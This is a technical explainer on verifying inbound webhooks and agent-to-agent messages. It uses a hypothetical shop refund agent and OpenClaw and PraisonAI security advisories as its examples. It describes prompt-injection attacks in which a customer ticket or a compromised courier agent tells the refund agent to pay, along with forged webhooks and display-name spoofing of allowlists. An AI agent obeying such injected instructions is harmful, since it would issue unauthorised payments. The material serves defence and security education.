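# Trust in Inbound Webhooks and Agent-to-Agent Messages

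## How an outside message becomes work for an agent

A webhook is an HTTP request that one online service sends to another when an event happens. The receiver registers the address for these requests beforehand. A payment company sends a webhook when a card payment clears, and a code host sends one when a programmer uploads a change. The older method was polling, in which the receiving program repeatedly fetched the same page to check for changes.

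The developer Jeff Lindsay, who writes online as progrium, coined the term "webhook" in 2007. In *Web hooks to revolutionize the web*, progrium (2007) defined webhooks as "user defined callbacks made with HTTP POST" and compared them to re-routing the output of a Unix program. The user names an address, and the application posts its event data there. The post does not discuss how the receiving script should tell a real event from a fake one. In *From Webhooks to the Evented Web*, progrium (2012) called the idea a loose architectural pattern with no specification. Each service that sends webhooks has therefore had to decide for itself how to prove where they came from.

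In 2007 the receiver was typically a short script. Bugs aside, a fake webhook could only make the script do what its programmer had written it to do, at the wrong time or with the wrong values. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, functions that send an email, run a command or issue a payment. When an agent receives a webhook, the wording of the payload (the body of the message, not including its headers and signature) can affect which tool the agent uses and what it uses that tool on.

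Ingress is any route by which an outside message reaches an agent without the agent requesting it. Examples include webhooks, chat messages, incoming email, and messages from a peer agent, which is another agent that sends it requests or results. Peer agents sometimes send these messages through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. A link is an unverified edge if the receiver accepts messages without checking their origin.

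### A shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that may issue refunds of up to 200 euros. The shop's payment service sends the agent webhooks about charges and disputes. A helpdesk platform forwards customers' tickets to it. A courier company's agent sends it messages about parcels, including the parcel for order 81, for which the customer paid 120 euros.

The 200-euro limit doesn't protect the shop on this order, because the payment is 120 euros. Any message that gets the agent to pay when the shop owes nothing costs the shop that amount.

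### From request to tool call

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation into five stages: initialization, input, inference, decision and execution. An outside message enters at the input stage, and by the end of execution the agent may have spent money because of it. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, links a language model to a command shell, files, a browser and many messaging platforms (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*). Its documentation is detailed enough to trace a message through real software.

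Say the payment service reports a double charge. Its server sends a POST request to the shop's endpoint with the event in the body. OpenClaw keeps this route off until the operator enables it, according to its *Inbound webhooks*.

The receiving program then checks a credential. Many services sign each webhook with an HMAC, a code that only a holder of a shared secret can compute from the message. OpenClaw's general-purpose hook uses a simpler credential, a secret token in the request header. The endpoint returns an error for a wrong token and, after 20 failures within a minute, throttles further bad attempts from that client. According to OpenClaw's settings reference, hook tokens "grant ingress access, not an authenticated sender identity". External senders share the one token, so if the shop gives it to both the payment service and the courier, either could submit an event in the other's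 name.

Messages from chat platforms also go through a sender check. An adapter for the platform takes the event and looks up the sender on an allowlist of senders whose messages the agent will accept. A generic HTTP hook has no verified sender to look up, but the operator can restrict which agents and sessions a request may reach.

A session is one conversation with its stored history, so the choice of session determines what else is in the model's context. OpenClaw gives each hook request a fresh session by default, though an operator can let repeated events share one. The key that selects the session grants no permissions; OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls it "a routing selector, not an authorization token". GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in its advisory database, describes a flaw through which outside data could influence the session key even where the operator had forbidden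 callers to choose one. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity and notes that it did not by itself let anyone run commands on the host. For the shop, such a flaw might put a customer's ticket into a conversation about somebody else's order.

The sender receives a response at about this point. An HTTP success code from OpenClaw ordinarily means that the gateway has admitted the run, but the model may not have started yet. The payment service will therefore log a successful delivery whether the agent then acts correctly, acts incorrectly or does nothing.

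Next the framework assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the session's history and the new message. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top, as a combination of a base prompt, descriptions of skills (add-on instruction files), context files from the workspace and any overrides for the run. How the message is added depends on the address the sender used. By default, text sent to the "agent" address gets a content wrapper, which surrounds outside text with markers and warnings. Text sent to the "wake" address enters as a system event without this wrapper, and OpenClaw tells operators to send only short notifications of their own there.

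The model's output is either text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the refund tool with order 81 and 120 euros. The runtime carries out the call. Some OpenClaw tools run inside the agent's own process, while shell commands run either in a sandbox or directly on the host machine. A sandbox restricts the files, network addresses and credentials an agent can reach. In the default set-up for a single trusted operator, commands on the host need no approval. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that policy checks at this late stage receive a well-formed tool call but no information about why the model produced it. The shop's refund function doesn't receive that information either, so it issues the refund because the order exists and the amount is under the limit.

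### What the receiver has to establish

Four separate questions arise along that path:

- Origin: did the stated party send this message?
- Integrity: is the message unaltered and new?
- Authority: what may that party order?
- Instruction: is the text data, or an instruction to carry out?

Ordinary software can verify a message's origin and integrity before the model runs. It also matters whether the message is new, because someone can send a genuine, correctly signed message a second time, which is called replay. If a notice of a double charge is replayed, a receiver that keeps no record of what it has already handled may issue two refunds instead of one. OpenClaw's hooks accept an idempotency key, a label that lets a sender retry a request without starting the work twice. This handles honest retries, but it doesn't stop someone from resending an old request under a new key, because the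 caller chooses the key.

The shop has to write a policy that sets out what each sender has the authority to order. The courier knows whether it lost the parcel, so its agent can report a loss, but the shop decides whether a loss earns the customer a refund. The courier therefore has no authority to order a refund, even in a genuine message. OpenClaw takes a coarser approach, in which everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. It recommends separate installations for people who do not trust one another. This is reasonable for a small team but does not suit a refund agent, whose job is to deal with customers and couriers on different terms.

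The scripts of 2007 rarely had to deal with instructions in a payload, because their code handled the payload as values. A language model may treat any part of the payload as something to act on, and verifying the payload's origin does not prevent this. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that a manager has approved a refund for order 81, and tells the agent to pay it. The helpdesk platform signs the webhook that carries the ticket, and the shop's program checks the signature. The check correctly passes, because the platform sent the message and nobody has changed it. But the signature does not show whether the customer was telling the truth or whether the agent should obey.

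The gap has already shown up in practice. Suwansathit and colleagues cite cases in which OpenClaw forwarded the contents of authenticated events from the chat platform Slack to the agent without cleaning them, and another in which it put a Slack channel's descriptive data in the system prompt. Slack had sent the data in these cases, but even a sender with full authority can pass on other people's words. If the shop's owner forwards an angry customer's email to the agent, the owner is the sender, but the customer wrote most of the text.

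OpenClaw takes a similar approach to defence: first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assume that someone can still manipulate the model. The project closes reports of prompt injection as "no action" unless the attack gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection happens when someone without authority places text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularized the name that September. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the instruction is in outside material that the model processes, such as a web page.

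Databases once had a similar problem. If a website built its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the database could run the visitor's text as part of the command, an attack called SQL injection. The fix was the parameterized query, in which the program sets the query's structure first and adds the visitor's input afterwards, so the database cannot parse that input as a command.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not carry over. A query language has a grammar with separate places for commands and values, which natural language lacks. The model receives everything, including the shop's rules and the customer's ticket, as one stream of tokens (the word fragments it processes), and its training has taught it to follow instructions wherever they appear.

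Developers label each stretch of the input with a role, such as system, user or tool, and the model is supposed to give some roles more weight than others. Earlier studies found that moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves the output unchanged. Either the model mistakes the role, or it identifies the role correctly and ignores the ranking, and the output alone cannot show which. To separate these explanations, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) uses an attack that can succeed only if the model gets the role wrong. The paper reports that role confusion predicts the success of both this attack and standard injections against agents. If this is right, a role label is one cue among several, and a ticket written in the style of an operator's instruction can outweigh it.

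*Adaptive Evaluation* concludes that nobody can enforce the separation between instructions and data inside the model and that developers must enforce it outside. The evidence it cites shows only that current models do not keep the two usably apart and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reliably makes them do so. A later training method might succeed, but that possibility makes little difference to a shop that wants to deploy a refund agent now.

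The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives much the same practical advice. In December 2025 it warned that people who equate prompt injection with SQL injection put their systems at risk, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the agency describes models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to rely mainly on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. It measures the danger by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the shop, that means a stranger issuing refunds of up to 200 euros at a time.

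### Who might send a bad message

The weakest attacker is a stranger who knows only the endpoint's address. He can send a forged signal, such as a fake payment event, and hope that nobody checks it. A sound check of the message's origin stops him at the network edge. Deng and colleagues assume that attackers cannot get past the host's cryptographic authentication, which largely excludes him from their analysis. He probably should be included, since ten of the 35 OpenClaw advisories on messaging channels that Suwansathit and colleagues examine closely concern webhooks that the software accepted without proper verification.

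An ordinary user of a connected platform can attack without forging anything, because the shop's customers are supposed to write tickets and the helpdesk is supposed to deliver them. He exploits the authority question by asking for something he has no right to, and the instruction question by wording the ticket so that the model acts on it. If the allowlist relies on display names, which users can change at will, he may also be able to pass for somebody else. This attacker overlaps with two of the three profiles that Deng and colleagues describe: an outsider who plants content for the agent to process, and an authorized but malicious user of a shared system. The third, the supplier of a poisoned plugin, does not attack through messages.

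A malicious or compromised peer agent starts from a stronger position. The courier's agent holds valid credentials, so if someone takes it over, its messages will pass every check of origin and integrity. The attacker can then exploit authority and instruction by having the agent report a loss that never happened, or tell the shop's agent to refund order 81. Agents inside one installation may be even more exposed. OpenClaw allows messaging between agents by default, and an agent outside a sandbox can read and write to the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. Based on their threat model, Suwansathit and colleagues judge communication between agents to be open to attack at all six stages of an intrusion, from first access to final damage. But only one of the 470 advisories they collected concerns this route, which they attribute to its novelty.

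The last attacker is an intermediary, a relay or broker that passes messages between agents. It can alter the order number in a loss report, hold the report back or deliver it twice, which leaves the integrity question open. Encrypting the connections does not help, because the relay is a legitimate endpoint of both and has access to the plain text. If the shop authenticates only the relay, the origin question is open as well, because the shop knows which relay delivered the message but cannot verify that the courier wrote it. OpenClaw's gateway plays a similar role within a single installation, brokering traffic among the other components. It accounts for 121 of the 470 advisories, more than any other part of the system, and Suwansathit and colleagues warn that whoever controls it gains access to every component it connects.

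## Checking that a webhook is genuine

To fool the shop, a stranger who knows only its endpoint's address has to make a fake event look as if the payment service sent it. Cryptography can make that practically impossible, as long as the receiving program checks every event using data the stranger cannot influence. In most of the 2026 cases described below, the programs skipped the check or let the sender supply some of the facts it relied on, and nobody found a fault in the cryptographic code itself.

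### Computing the code

When the shop registers its endpoint, the shop and the payment service each store the same secret, a long random string. For every event, the payment service computes an HMAC from the message and the secret and sends the result in a header. The shop repeats the computation and compares the two results. The usual version, HMAC-SHA256, relies on the hash function SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. If H is the hash function, K the secret and m the message, then

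HMAC(K, m) = H( (K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

Here K₀ is the secret, padded with zero bytes to 64 bytes, the block size of SHA-256. If the secret is longer than that, the program hashes it first. The constant ipad is the byte 0x36 repeated 64 times, and opad is 0x5c repeated 64 times. The sign ⊕ means bitwise exclusive or, and ‖ means concatenation.

The outer hash hides the inner hash's final state, which an attacker could otherwise use to forge a message. SHA-256 processes its input block by block and outputs its internal state after the last block. If the code were a single hash, H(K ‖ m), anyone who held it could resume from that state and compute a valid code for a longer message beginning with m, without knowing K.

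GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* includes a test case. The secret is `It's a Secret to Everybody` and the payload is `Hello, World!`. The secret has 26 bytes, so the program adds 38 zero bytes. Its first letter, I, is the byte 0x49, which becomes 0x7f after the exclusive or with 0x36 and 0x15 after the one with 0x5c. The inner hash takes the 64 masked bytes and the 13 bytes of the payload, 77 in all, and returns 32 bytes. The outer hash takes 64 + 32 = 96 bytes and returns the final code, which in hexadecimal is

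`757107ea0eb2509fc211221cce984b8a37570b6d7586c22c46f4379c8b043e17`

GitHub sends this value in a header, after the prefix `sha256=`. If a receiver's program produces a different value, it has a bug, often in how it handles text. For example, if a text editor has changed the straight apostrophe in the secret to a curly one, the secret grows from 26 bytes to 28 and the program produces a completely different value.

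### From the code to a decision

A full check has five steps:

1. Read the body as raw bytes and keep them, before any parsing.
2. Recompute the code over exactly what the provider signed.
3. Compare it with the code in the header in constant time, and reject the request if they differ or the header is missing.
4. Reject the request if its signed timestamp is too old.
5. Look up the event's identifier in a record of events already accepted. Reject a repeat; otherwise store the identifier and queue the work.

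The raw bytes matter because JSON, the usual format for these payloads, allows the same data to be written in many ways. A web framework might parse `{"amount": 120.00}` and write it out again as `{"amount":120.0}`, which changes the HMAC and makes the receiver reject a genuine event. Stripe, the payment company, warns that any change to the raw body makes verification fail, and GitHub gives a similar warning about proxies and load balancers that modify the payload or headers. Stripe's sample Go code reads at most 65,536 bytes, which stops a stranger from filling the server's memory before the check starts.

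Constant time in step 3 means that the comparison takes equally long wherever the first difference is. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong character, so a guess with a longer correct beginning takes slightly longer to fail. With perfect measurements, an attacker could use this to work out the 64 hexadecimal digits one at a time, in at most 64 × 16 = 1,024 guesses, instead of searching 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for the whole code. Network noise makes the real attack far harder, but a constant-time comparison takes only one library call, and GitHub tells developers never to use the plain `==` operator here.

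### Replays

Suppose that at 12:00 the payment service signs a notice that it has charged the customer twice for order 81. The shop's agent refunds 120 euros within a minute. Someone who can read the logs of a proxy in front of the shop copies the whole request and sends it to the same endpoint at 12:03.

The signature is correct because the copy is identical to the original. The shop accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds old and this one is 180 seconds old, so the copy also passes the time check. Only step 5 stops the request. If the shop keeps no record of identifiers, the agent receives a second apparently valid notice and may pay another 120 euros. At 12:06 the copy would be 360 seconds old, and it would fail the time check.

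Those 300 seconds are the default in Stripe's Go library, according to its entry on pkg.go.dev. Stripe computes the HMAC over the timestamp, a full stop and the raw body, joined in that order, so the attacker can't give an old message a new time without invalidating its signature. The receiver's clock has to be accurate for the time check to work, and Stripe recommends synchronizing it over the network. A tolerance of 0 turns the check off, but an operator who wanted the strictest possible rule could easily choose it.

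To stop replays alone, a receiver would need to keep its record of event identifiers only for the length of the timestamp tolerance. Legitimate repeats require keeping it longer. Stripe retries a failed delivery for up to three days, and a developer can resend an event by hand for up to 30 days. Each attempt carries a new timestamp and signature, so it passes the time check. A shop therefore needs to keep identifiers for about a month to recognize events it has already acted on. Sent's *Webhook Security*, the documentation of a messaging service, warns developers not to build the key for this record from the timestamp, because the timestamp changes with each attempt.

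Even checking the event identifier doesn't catch every duplicate. Stripe sometimes generates two separate events for one occurrence, and advises receivers to identify these by the event type together with the object's identifier. The shop would also benefit from a limit on refunds in its own database, such as one for each duplicate charge, whatever the webhooks contain.

In step 5, the program must look up and store the identifier in a single database operation. If it looks up the identifier first and stores it later, two copies that arrive at the same moment can both pass. OpenWork Labs' *Telegram bot webhook ingress* describes an endpoint that durably claims each update's identifier and acknowledges the update before a worker processes it from a queue. If a program stores the identifier but crashes before queuing the work, it will treat the retry as a duplicate and lose the event. Storing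 the identifier and the queued job in one transaction avoids that.

### What GitHub, Stripe and Telegram prove

The three companies offer their customers different amounts of protection. GitHub computes its HMAC over the payload alone. This establishes origin and detects changes, but the signature doesn't cover a timestamp, so a copied request keeps a valid signature until the customer changes the secret. A GitHub receiver therefore can't rely on a time check and has to recognize repeats by their content for as long as they could do harm. An identifier in an unsigned header doesn't help, because whoever resends the request can change it. The *Merchant Webhook Integration Guide* from the payment processor Confirmo gives the general rule that receivers should base decisions only on the signed body, not on unsigned headers.

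Stripe also signs the time and generates a separate secret for each endpoint. When a customer replaces a secret, the old one can stay valid for up to 24 hours. During that period, Stripe sends one signature for each secret, and the receiver accepts the event if either matches. The header also labels each signature with the version of the scheme, and Stripe tells receivers to ignore every version except the current one. This prevents a downgrade attack, in which an attacker picks the weakest version that the receiver still supports.

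The chat platform Telegram does not sign its webhook requests. A developer who registers an address can supply a secret token, which Telegram then includes in a header of every request, according to effect-ak's *setWebhook*, a copy of the entry in Telegram's manual. The token shows that the sender knows the secret, but it is not tied to the request's body. Someone who copies a Telegram request can therefore use its token to forge any message, from any user, until the developer changes the token, whereas someone who copies a signed Stripe event can only send that event again.

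Telegram's *API changelog* shows that the secret token was added in the first update after version 6.0 (April 2022). Telegram had previously recommended using a secret path in the webhook address, and its example used the bot's access token as that path. Servers and proxies routinely log request addresses, so this puts the access token into log files, and anyone who obtains it can call Telegram's interface as the bot.

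Telegram and Stripe also publish the network address ranges from which they send webhooks, and Stripe recommends filtering by source address as well as checking signatures. Address filtering is not enough on its own, because anyone can create a Telegram bot and register the shop's endpoint as its webhook address. Telegram's real servers will then deliver that bot's messages to the shop. The secret token guards against this, and Telegram's manual describes it as a way to make sure that "the webhook was set by you".

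A secret token protects a webhook only if the receiving program checks it. Crystal Garage's *Telegram bot*, a small library for the Crystal programming language, can register a secret token with Telegram, but its built-in server does not yet check the header that carries it. The documentation states this limitation and refers developers who need the check to other software. A developer who sets the token but skips that paragraph still accepts unverified requests.

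### Public-key signatures

With an HMAC, the receiver holds the same secret as the sender, so anyone who steals the receiver's configuration can forge events. A public-key signature removes this risk because the sender signs with a private key that it never shares, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures.

The scheme that several webhook providers have chosen, Ed25519, works with points on an elliptic curve. B is a fixed point known to everyone. The provider has a secret number a, and its public key is the point A = aB. To sign a message m, the provider derives a second secret number r from its private key and m, and computes

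R = rB and S = r + H(R ‖ A ‖ m) · a

where H is the hash function SHA-512 and the provider reduces S modulo the order of B (the number of distinct multiples of B). The signature is the pair (R, S). The receiver checks that

S · B = R + H(R ‖ A ‖ m) · A

The two sides are equal because S · B = rB + H(R ‖ A ‖ m) · aB. To produce a matching S for another message, a forger would have to recover a from A, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on today's computers.

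If a provider uses one public-key pair to sign events for all its customers, an event meant for one customer will also pass the signature check at another. The receiver therefore has to confirm that the signed body names its own account. An HMAC secret that belongs to a single endpoint makes this extra check unnecessary.

### The Standard Webhooks specification

A developer who receives events from ten services may need ten versions of the check. Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* presents a common format. A committee oversees it, with members from Zapier, Twilio, Kong and other companies. The project's list of compatible implementations includes OpenAI's. In *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0*, Willison called it "a loose specification" and recommended it even to people who do not intend to follow it precisely.

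A request in this format includes three headers: an identifier, a timestamp and one or more signatures. Prividium's *Verifying Signatures* explains that the identifier stays the same across retries and is used to detect repeats. The sender joins the identifier, the timestamp and the raw body with full stops and signs the result. The signature therefore covers both the identifier and the timestamp, which steps 4 and 5 depend on. Neither GitHub's nor Telegram's scheme covers both.

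The label `v1` marks an HMAC-SHA256 signature and `v1a` an Ed25519 one. Confirmo and Starbridge both use `v1a`, and Confirmo publishes its public keys. Software support for `v1a` is more limited. According to the documentation of *standardwebhooks 0.2.0*, a library for the D language, the official reference libraries include only the HMAC version. The D library's core skips signatures with unrecognized labels, and the library offers Ed25519 as an optional extra.

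Providers that follow the specification still differ in how they derive the HMAC key from the secret. AhaSend, an email delivery service, uses the text of the secret exactly as the customer sees it. Sent tells customers to decode the text first and use the resulting bytes. A library written for one convention will reject every genuine delivery under the other. This failure is safe, but an operator who sees only rejected events may be tempted to turn the check off.

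Another approach, proposed in an IETF draft, is to put a signed token in the request's authorization header and leave the event data in the body. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

### Checks that did not run

When a receiver cannot carry out the check, it can accept the message (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). The most common reason a webhook check cannot run is that nobody has entered the secret.

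PraisonAI, an open-source framework for agents, failed open in this way in its adapters for the messaging service WhatsApp and the issue tracker Linear. GitLab's *GHSA-x92v-rpx6-p6cw* (2026) describes how each adapter verified signatures only if its settings included a secret, which a fresh install does not have. The verification function was correct and compared signatures in constant time, but the program never called it without a secret. Anyone who could reach the endpoint could forge a WhatsApp message from any sender, and the agent would process it as real. On Linear, a forged event could make the agent comment on issues that no genuine event had mentioned. Without a secret, the Linear adapter logged a warning but still started. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-57122 in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws.

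OpenClaw had the same fault in its Telegram adapter. If the operator turned on webhook mode without setting a secret, the program accepted requests without checking for Telegram's token, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25474* (2026). A forger could then fill in the numeric user ID of someone on the allowlist. That ID is the right field for an allowlist to use because Telegram users can't change it, unlike the names many adapters used. It gave no protection here because the forger wrote the entire request body.

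The flaw seems to have two catalogue numbers, since CVE-2026-28454 appears to describe it as well. OSV's *GHSA-fhvm-j76f-qmjv* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the same four code changes as GitLab's entry. Its title describes a different fault, a failed lookup of the channel type, so a reader searching by title could easily miss it. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.2* gives 2026.2.2 as the version limit, while the other two give 2026.2.1. VulnCheck and OSV credit different people with reporting the flaw, so the duplicate may have come from separate reports. Upgrading to 2026.2.2 or later meets the version limit in every record.

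The severity scores differ more than the version numbers do. They follow CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 that combines how easy an attack is with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Telegram flaw scores 7.5 in GitLab's entry, which counts serious damage to integrity only. It scores 9.8 in OSV's entry, which uses the same version of the scale but counts serious damage to all three. The score depends largely on whether it covers only the forged message or also what the agent can do with its tools after receiving it. An operator can judge those further effects for his own agent better than the maintainers of either database can.

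The fix made the adapter fail closed. OpenClaw now rejects a configuration that has a webhook address but no secret, and a second check prevents the webhook listener from starting if the secret is missing or empty. The developers also limited the size and duration of requests. By default, the listener now accepts connections only from the same machine, so an operator has to expose it deliberately.

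OpenClaw's optional voice-call plugin accepted unsigned requests as legitimate events when the operator had not entered the public key of Telnyx, a telephone service, as Tenable's *CVE-2026-26319* (2026) records. Telnyx signs its webhooks with Ed25519, a stronger kind of signature, but this made no difference because the plugin did not verify signatures without the key. One simple test would have revealed all three flaws. It starts the adapter without a secret or key, sends it an unsigned request and checks that the adapter refuses it.

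### Checks that trusted the wrong input

The same plugin can receive calls through Twilio, another telephone service. To check a Twilio signature, the plugin needs the public address to which Twilio sent the request. This is a problem for developers who use ngrok, a tunnel that gives a program on a laptop a public address, because the request reaches the program at a local address. OpenClaw offered users of ngrok's free tier a setting that avoided the problem by skipping the signature check. With the setting on and the tunnel open, anyone on the internet could send events without a valid signature, according to OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026).

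Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the bypass was a documented feature, described in the documentation as "less secure" rather than incorrect. Since the fix, the setting only lets the plugin rebuild the public address from forwarded headers when the request comes from the same machine. The plugin then checks the signature as usual.

Forwarded headers had already caused a flaw in the voice-call plugin, CVE-2026-28465, which Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes. A proxy that passes a request on can add these headers to record the original address and protocol. But a client can write the same headers itself, and unless the proxy overwrites them, the receiving program can't determine who wrote them. In some set-ups the plugin relied on these headers when verifying webhooks, so an outsider could influence the result. The repaired plugin ignores forwarded headers unless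 the operator has explicitly listed them as trusted. Operators who can't upgrade can have the outermost proxy strip the headers. Nobody has published a repaired version under the plugin's old name, which dates from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, so its remaining users have to switch packages.

The last case, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-41351* (2026), is a replay flaw in OpenClaw. A sender has to encode a signature's bytes as text to put it in a header. Two common encodings, Base64 and Base64URL, differ in two characters. For example, the bytes 0xFB 0xFF become `+/8=` in Base64 and `-_8=` in Base64URL. OpenClaw's signature check accepted either form, but its replay check treated them as two different requests. An attacker could therefore copy a Telnyx webhook, rewrite its signature in the other form and send it again.

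The safer design detects replays by comparing signed data, such as the event's identifier, or at least decodes the signature before looking it up. The severity score for this flaw is hard to follow because it counts a slight loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, although the obvious harm of a replay is that the receiver performs the same action twice.

| Flaw | Default state | CVSS score | Fixed in | Record |
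|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, no secret set | Secret unset, so check off | 8.6 | 4.6.59 | GitLab |
| OpenClaw, Telegram | Webhook mode off | 7.5 | 2026.2.1 | GitLab |
| Same flaw, second record | Webhook mode off | 9.8 | 2026.2.1 | OSV |
| Same flaw, third record | Webhook mode off | 8.2 (version 4) | 2026.2.2 | VulnCheck |
| OpenClaw, Telnyx key missing | Plugin off | 7.5 | 2026.2.14 | Tenable |
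| OpenClaw, Twilio tunnel | Plugin and exception off | 6.5 | 2026.2.14 | OSV |
| OpenClaw, forwarded headers | Plugin off | None given | 2026.2.3 | Corgea |
| OpenClaw, re-encoded signature | Not stated | 6.3 (version 4) | 2026.3.31 | OSV |

Nearly all the OpenClaw flaws were in features that are off by default, which limits how many installations they exposed. That default doesn't protect people who need the features. A person who wants an agent to answer the telephone will install the voice-call plugin, and a developer testing it on a laptop is quite likely to open a tunnel. PraisonAI's defaults were worse, since an operator who started either bot without changing anything had no signature check.

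### What the OpenClaw advisories count

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system with the flaw and by the stage of an attack at which an attacker could use it. For selected advisories, they also compared the code before and after the fix. The advisories came in three waves: 73 by mid-February from a coordinated audit, 150 more by the end of that month, and 247 in March and April.

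Of the 470 advisories, 119 (25.3%) concern channel input, the layer where messages from outside arrive. The gateway accounts for slightly more, at 25.7%. Each of OpenClaw's 15 adapters for messaging platforms checked senders and webhooks in its own way.

The paper closely examines only 35 advisories from this layer: 10 on webhook authentication, 13 on allowlists, and 12 on leaked credentials or injected content. It presents the 35 as the layer's advisories in the corpus it examined, but the number matches its February snapshot, which held 190 advisories in all. The paper doesn't break down the 84 that came later. If webhook failures made up the same share of those as of the 35, the full corpus would contain about 34 of them, but that is a guess, because the later reports came from a wider group of researchers who may have looked for other things.

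The paper also overgeneralizes about the repairs. It reports that the fixes "apply HMAC-SHA256 validation unconditionally". That can't be right for Telnyx, which signs with Ed25519, or for Telegram, which sends a plain token with no signature. The paper also describes the repairs in this layer as removing code rather than adding it. This is true of Twilio, where the developers deleted a shortcut, but the Telegram repair added two guards. The advisory for each fix is a better source for what it changed.

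The paper's explanation for the pattern is more convincing. The adapters had no shared code for verifying webhooks, so each developer solved the problem alone and several made similar mistakes. Suwansathit and colleagues propose one common interface, with a test suite that every new adapter must pass, and argue that it would have exposed the Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio flaws before release. The two adapters in PraisonAI, an unrelated project, contained the same faulty condition, which supports their view.

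A count of advisories measures how many flaws people found and reported in one very popular project. It does not show how often attackers used them or how many installations were open to attack. *Webhook Security in the Real World*, a survey of 100 webhook providers by the vendor ngrok, covers webhook security more widely, but only the measures that senders offer. It did not measure the share of receivers that use them to verify webhooks, and the flaws above suggest that this share could be a good deal lower than the share of senders that offer them.

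### Fetching the facts from the provider

A receiver can also avoid relying on the payload's contents. It treats the webhook as a notice that something may have happened, takes only an identifier from it, and gets the facts from the provider. Stripe supports this with "thin events", which contain basic information about the object concerned. The receiver fetches the rest from Stripe's API.

Suppose a stranger sends the shop a fake notice of a double charge on order 81, and the signature check has failed open. The shop's program takes the charge's identifier and requests the record over its own authenticated connection to the payment service. The record shows a single charge, so there is nothing to refund, and the fake notice has caused only a lookup. The program must build the address for this lookup itself, because a link in the payload could lead to a false record supplied by the stranger.

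Fetching also helps with replays. When the copied notice arrives at 12:03, the payment service's record already shows the refund. But if the copy arrives before the first refund has gone through, both lookups return an unrefunded charge, so the shop still needs its record of identifiers.

Fetching the record also helps when genuine events arrive late. Stripe doesn't guarantee that events arrive in order, so an agent could be notified that a dispute has opened after the dispute has already closed. The fetched record shows the current state, which is usually what a refund agent needs, but it can hide intermediate steps. If a dispute opens and closes before the program fetches the record, the program will see a closed dispute for both events.

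Checking each event with the provider takes at least one extra request, which adds delay. The shop can't act while the provider's API is down, and a stranger who sends thousands of fake notices can use up the shop's request limit unless the shop checks signatures first. The program also has to hold an API key, and depending on the key's permissions, a thief may be able to do much more damage with it than with a webhook secret. A key that can only read charges and disputes would limit that damage.

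Fetching the current record from the sender can partly replace verifying a signature. One of Stripe's sample handlers, written in Ruby for companies with several Stripe accounts, parses the body without verifying its signature, although Stripe tells developers elsewhere on the same page to always verify. When an event reports a new customer, the handler retrieves the customer's current record from Stripe before acting on it. A forged event with an invented customer would fail at that step, but a forger who named a real customer could still trigger the handler whenever they chose.

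Fetching works well for payments because the provider keeps an authoritative record of each one. For a chat message or helpdesk ticket, the shop can confirm with the platform that it exists and who sent it, but not that what it says is true. If a customer writes that a manager has already approved his refund, the platform will return that claim exactly as he wrote it.

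## Establishing who sent a message and what they may order

Suppose the shop's owner also gives the refund agent orders through a chat platform that signs its webhooks. A valid signature shows that the platform sent the event. But the platform signs every user's messages the same way, so the shop still has to work out which user wrote the message and whether that user may order a refund.

### From a platform account to a permission

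A chat platform usually describes the author of a message in several fields, such as an account identifier that the platform assigned, a username and a display name. The signature covers all of them, so an outsider can't change them in transit. But some are less reliable than others because the user chose them.

In OpenClaw, an account may talk to the agent if it matches an entry on the platform's allowlist. A second allowlist can limit who may give commands, which are messages that OpenClaw itself carries out, such as one that edits the allowlist. Neither list can express a rule like "refunds of up to 50 euros on the sender's own orders".

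An allowlist also needs to be safe when it is empty. On Telegram, an empty list in allowlist mode blocks all direct messages, and OpenClaw rejects the configuration, so the operator learns of the mistake at once. An asterisk admits everyone, but if several Telegram accounts share a restrictive list, an asterisk in one account's own list does not make that account public.

### Names that users can change

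Suwansathit and colleagues trace 13 of the OpenClaw advisories they examined to the same mistake, in which the adapter checked the allowlist against a name that users could change. The affected platforms include Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage, and all of them document the difference between their permanent identifiers and changeable names.

Nextcloud Talk, the chat program of a self-hosted office suite, sends two fields about a message's author. `actor.id` never changes after the account is opened, while `actor.name` is a display name that users can change themselves. OpenClaw's matching function compared the sender's identifier with the allowlist and, if that failed, tried the display name. If an operator allowed the account with the identifier `alice`, a user with the identifier `bob` could therefore change his display name to `alice` and pass.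 The webhook would be genuine and accurate, because his display name would be `alice`.

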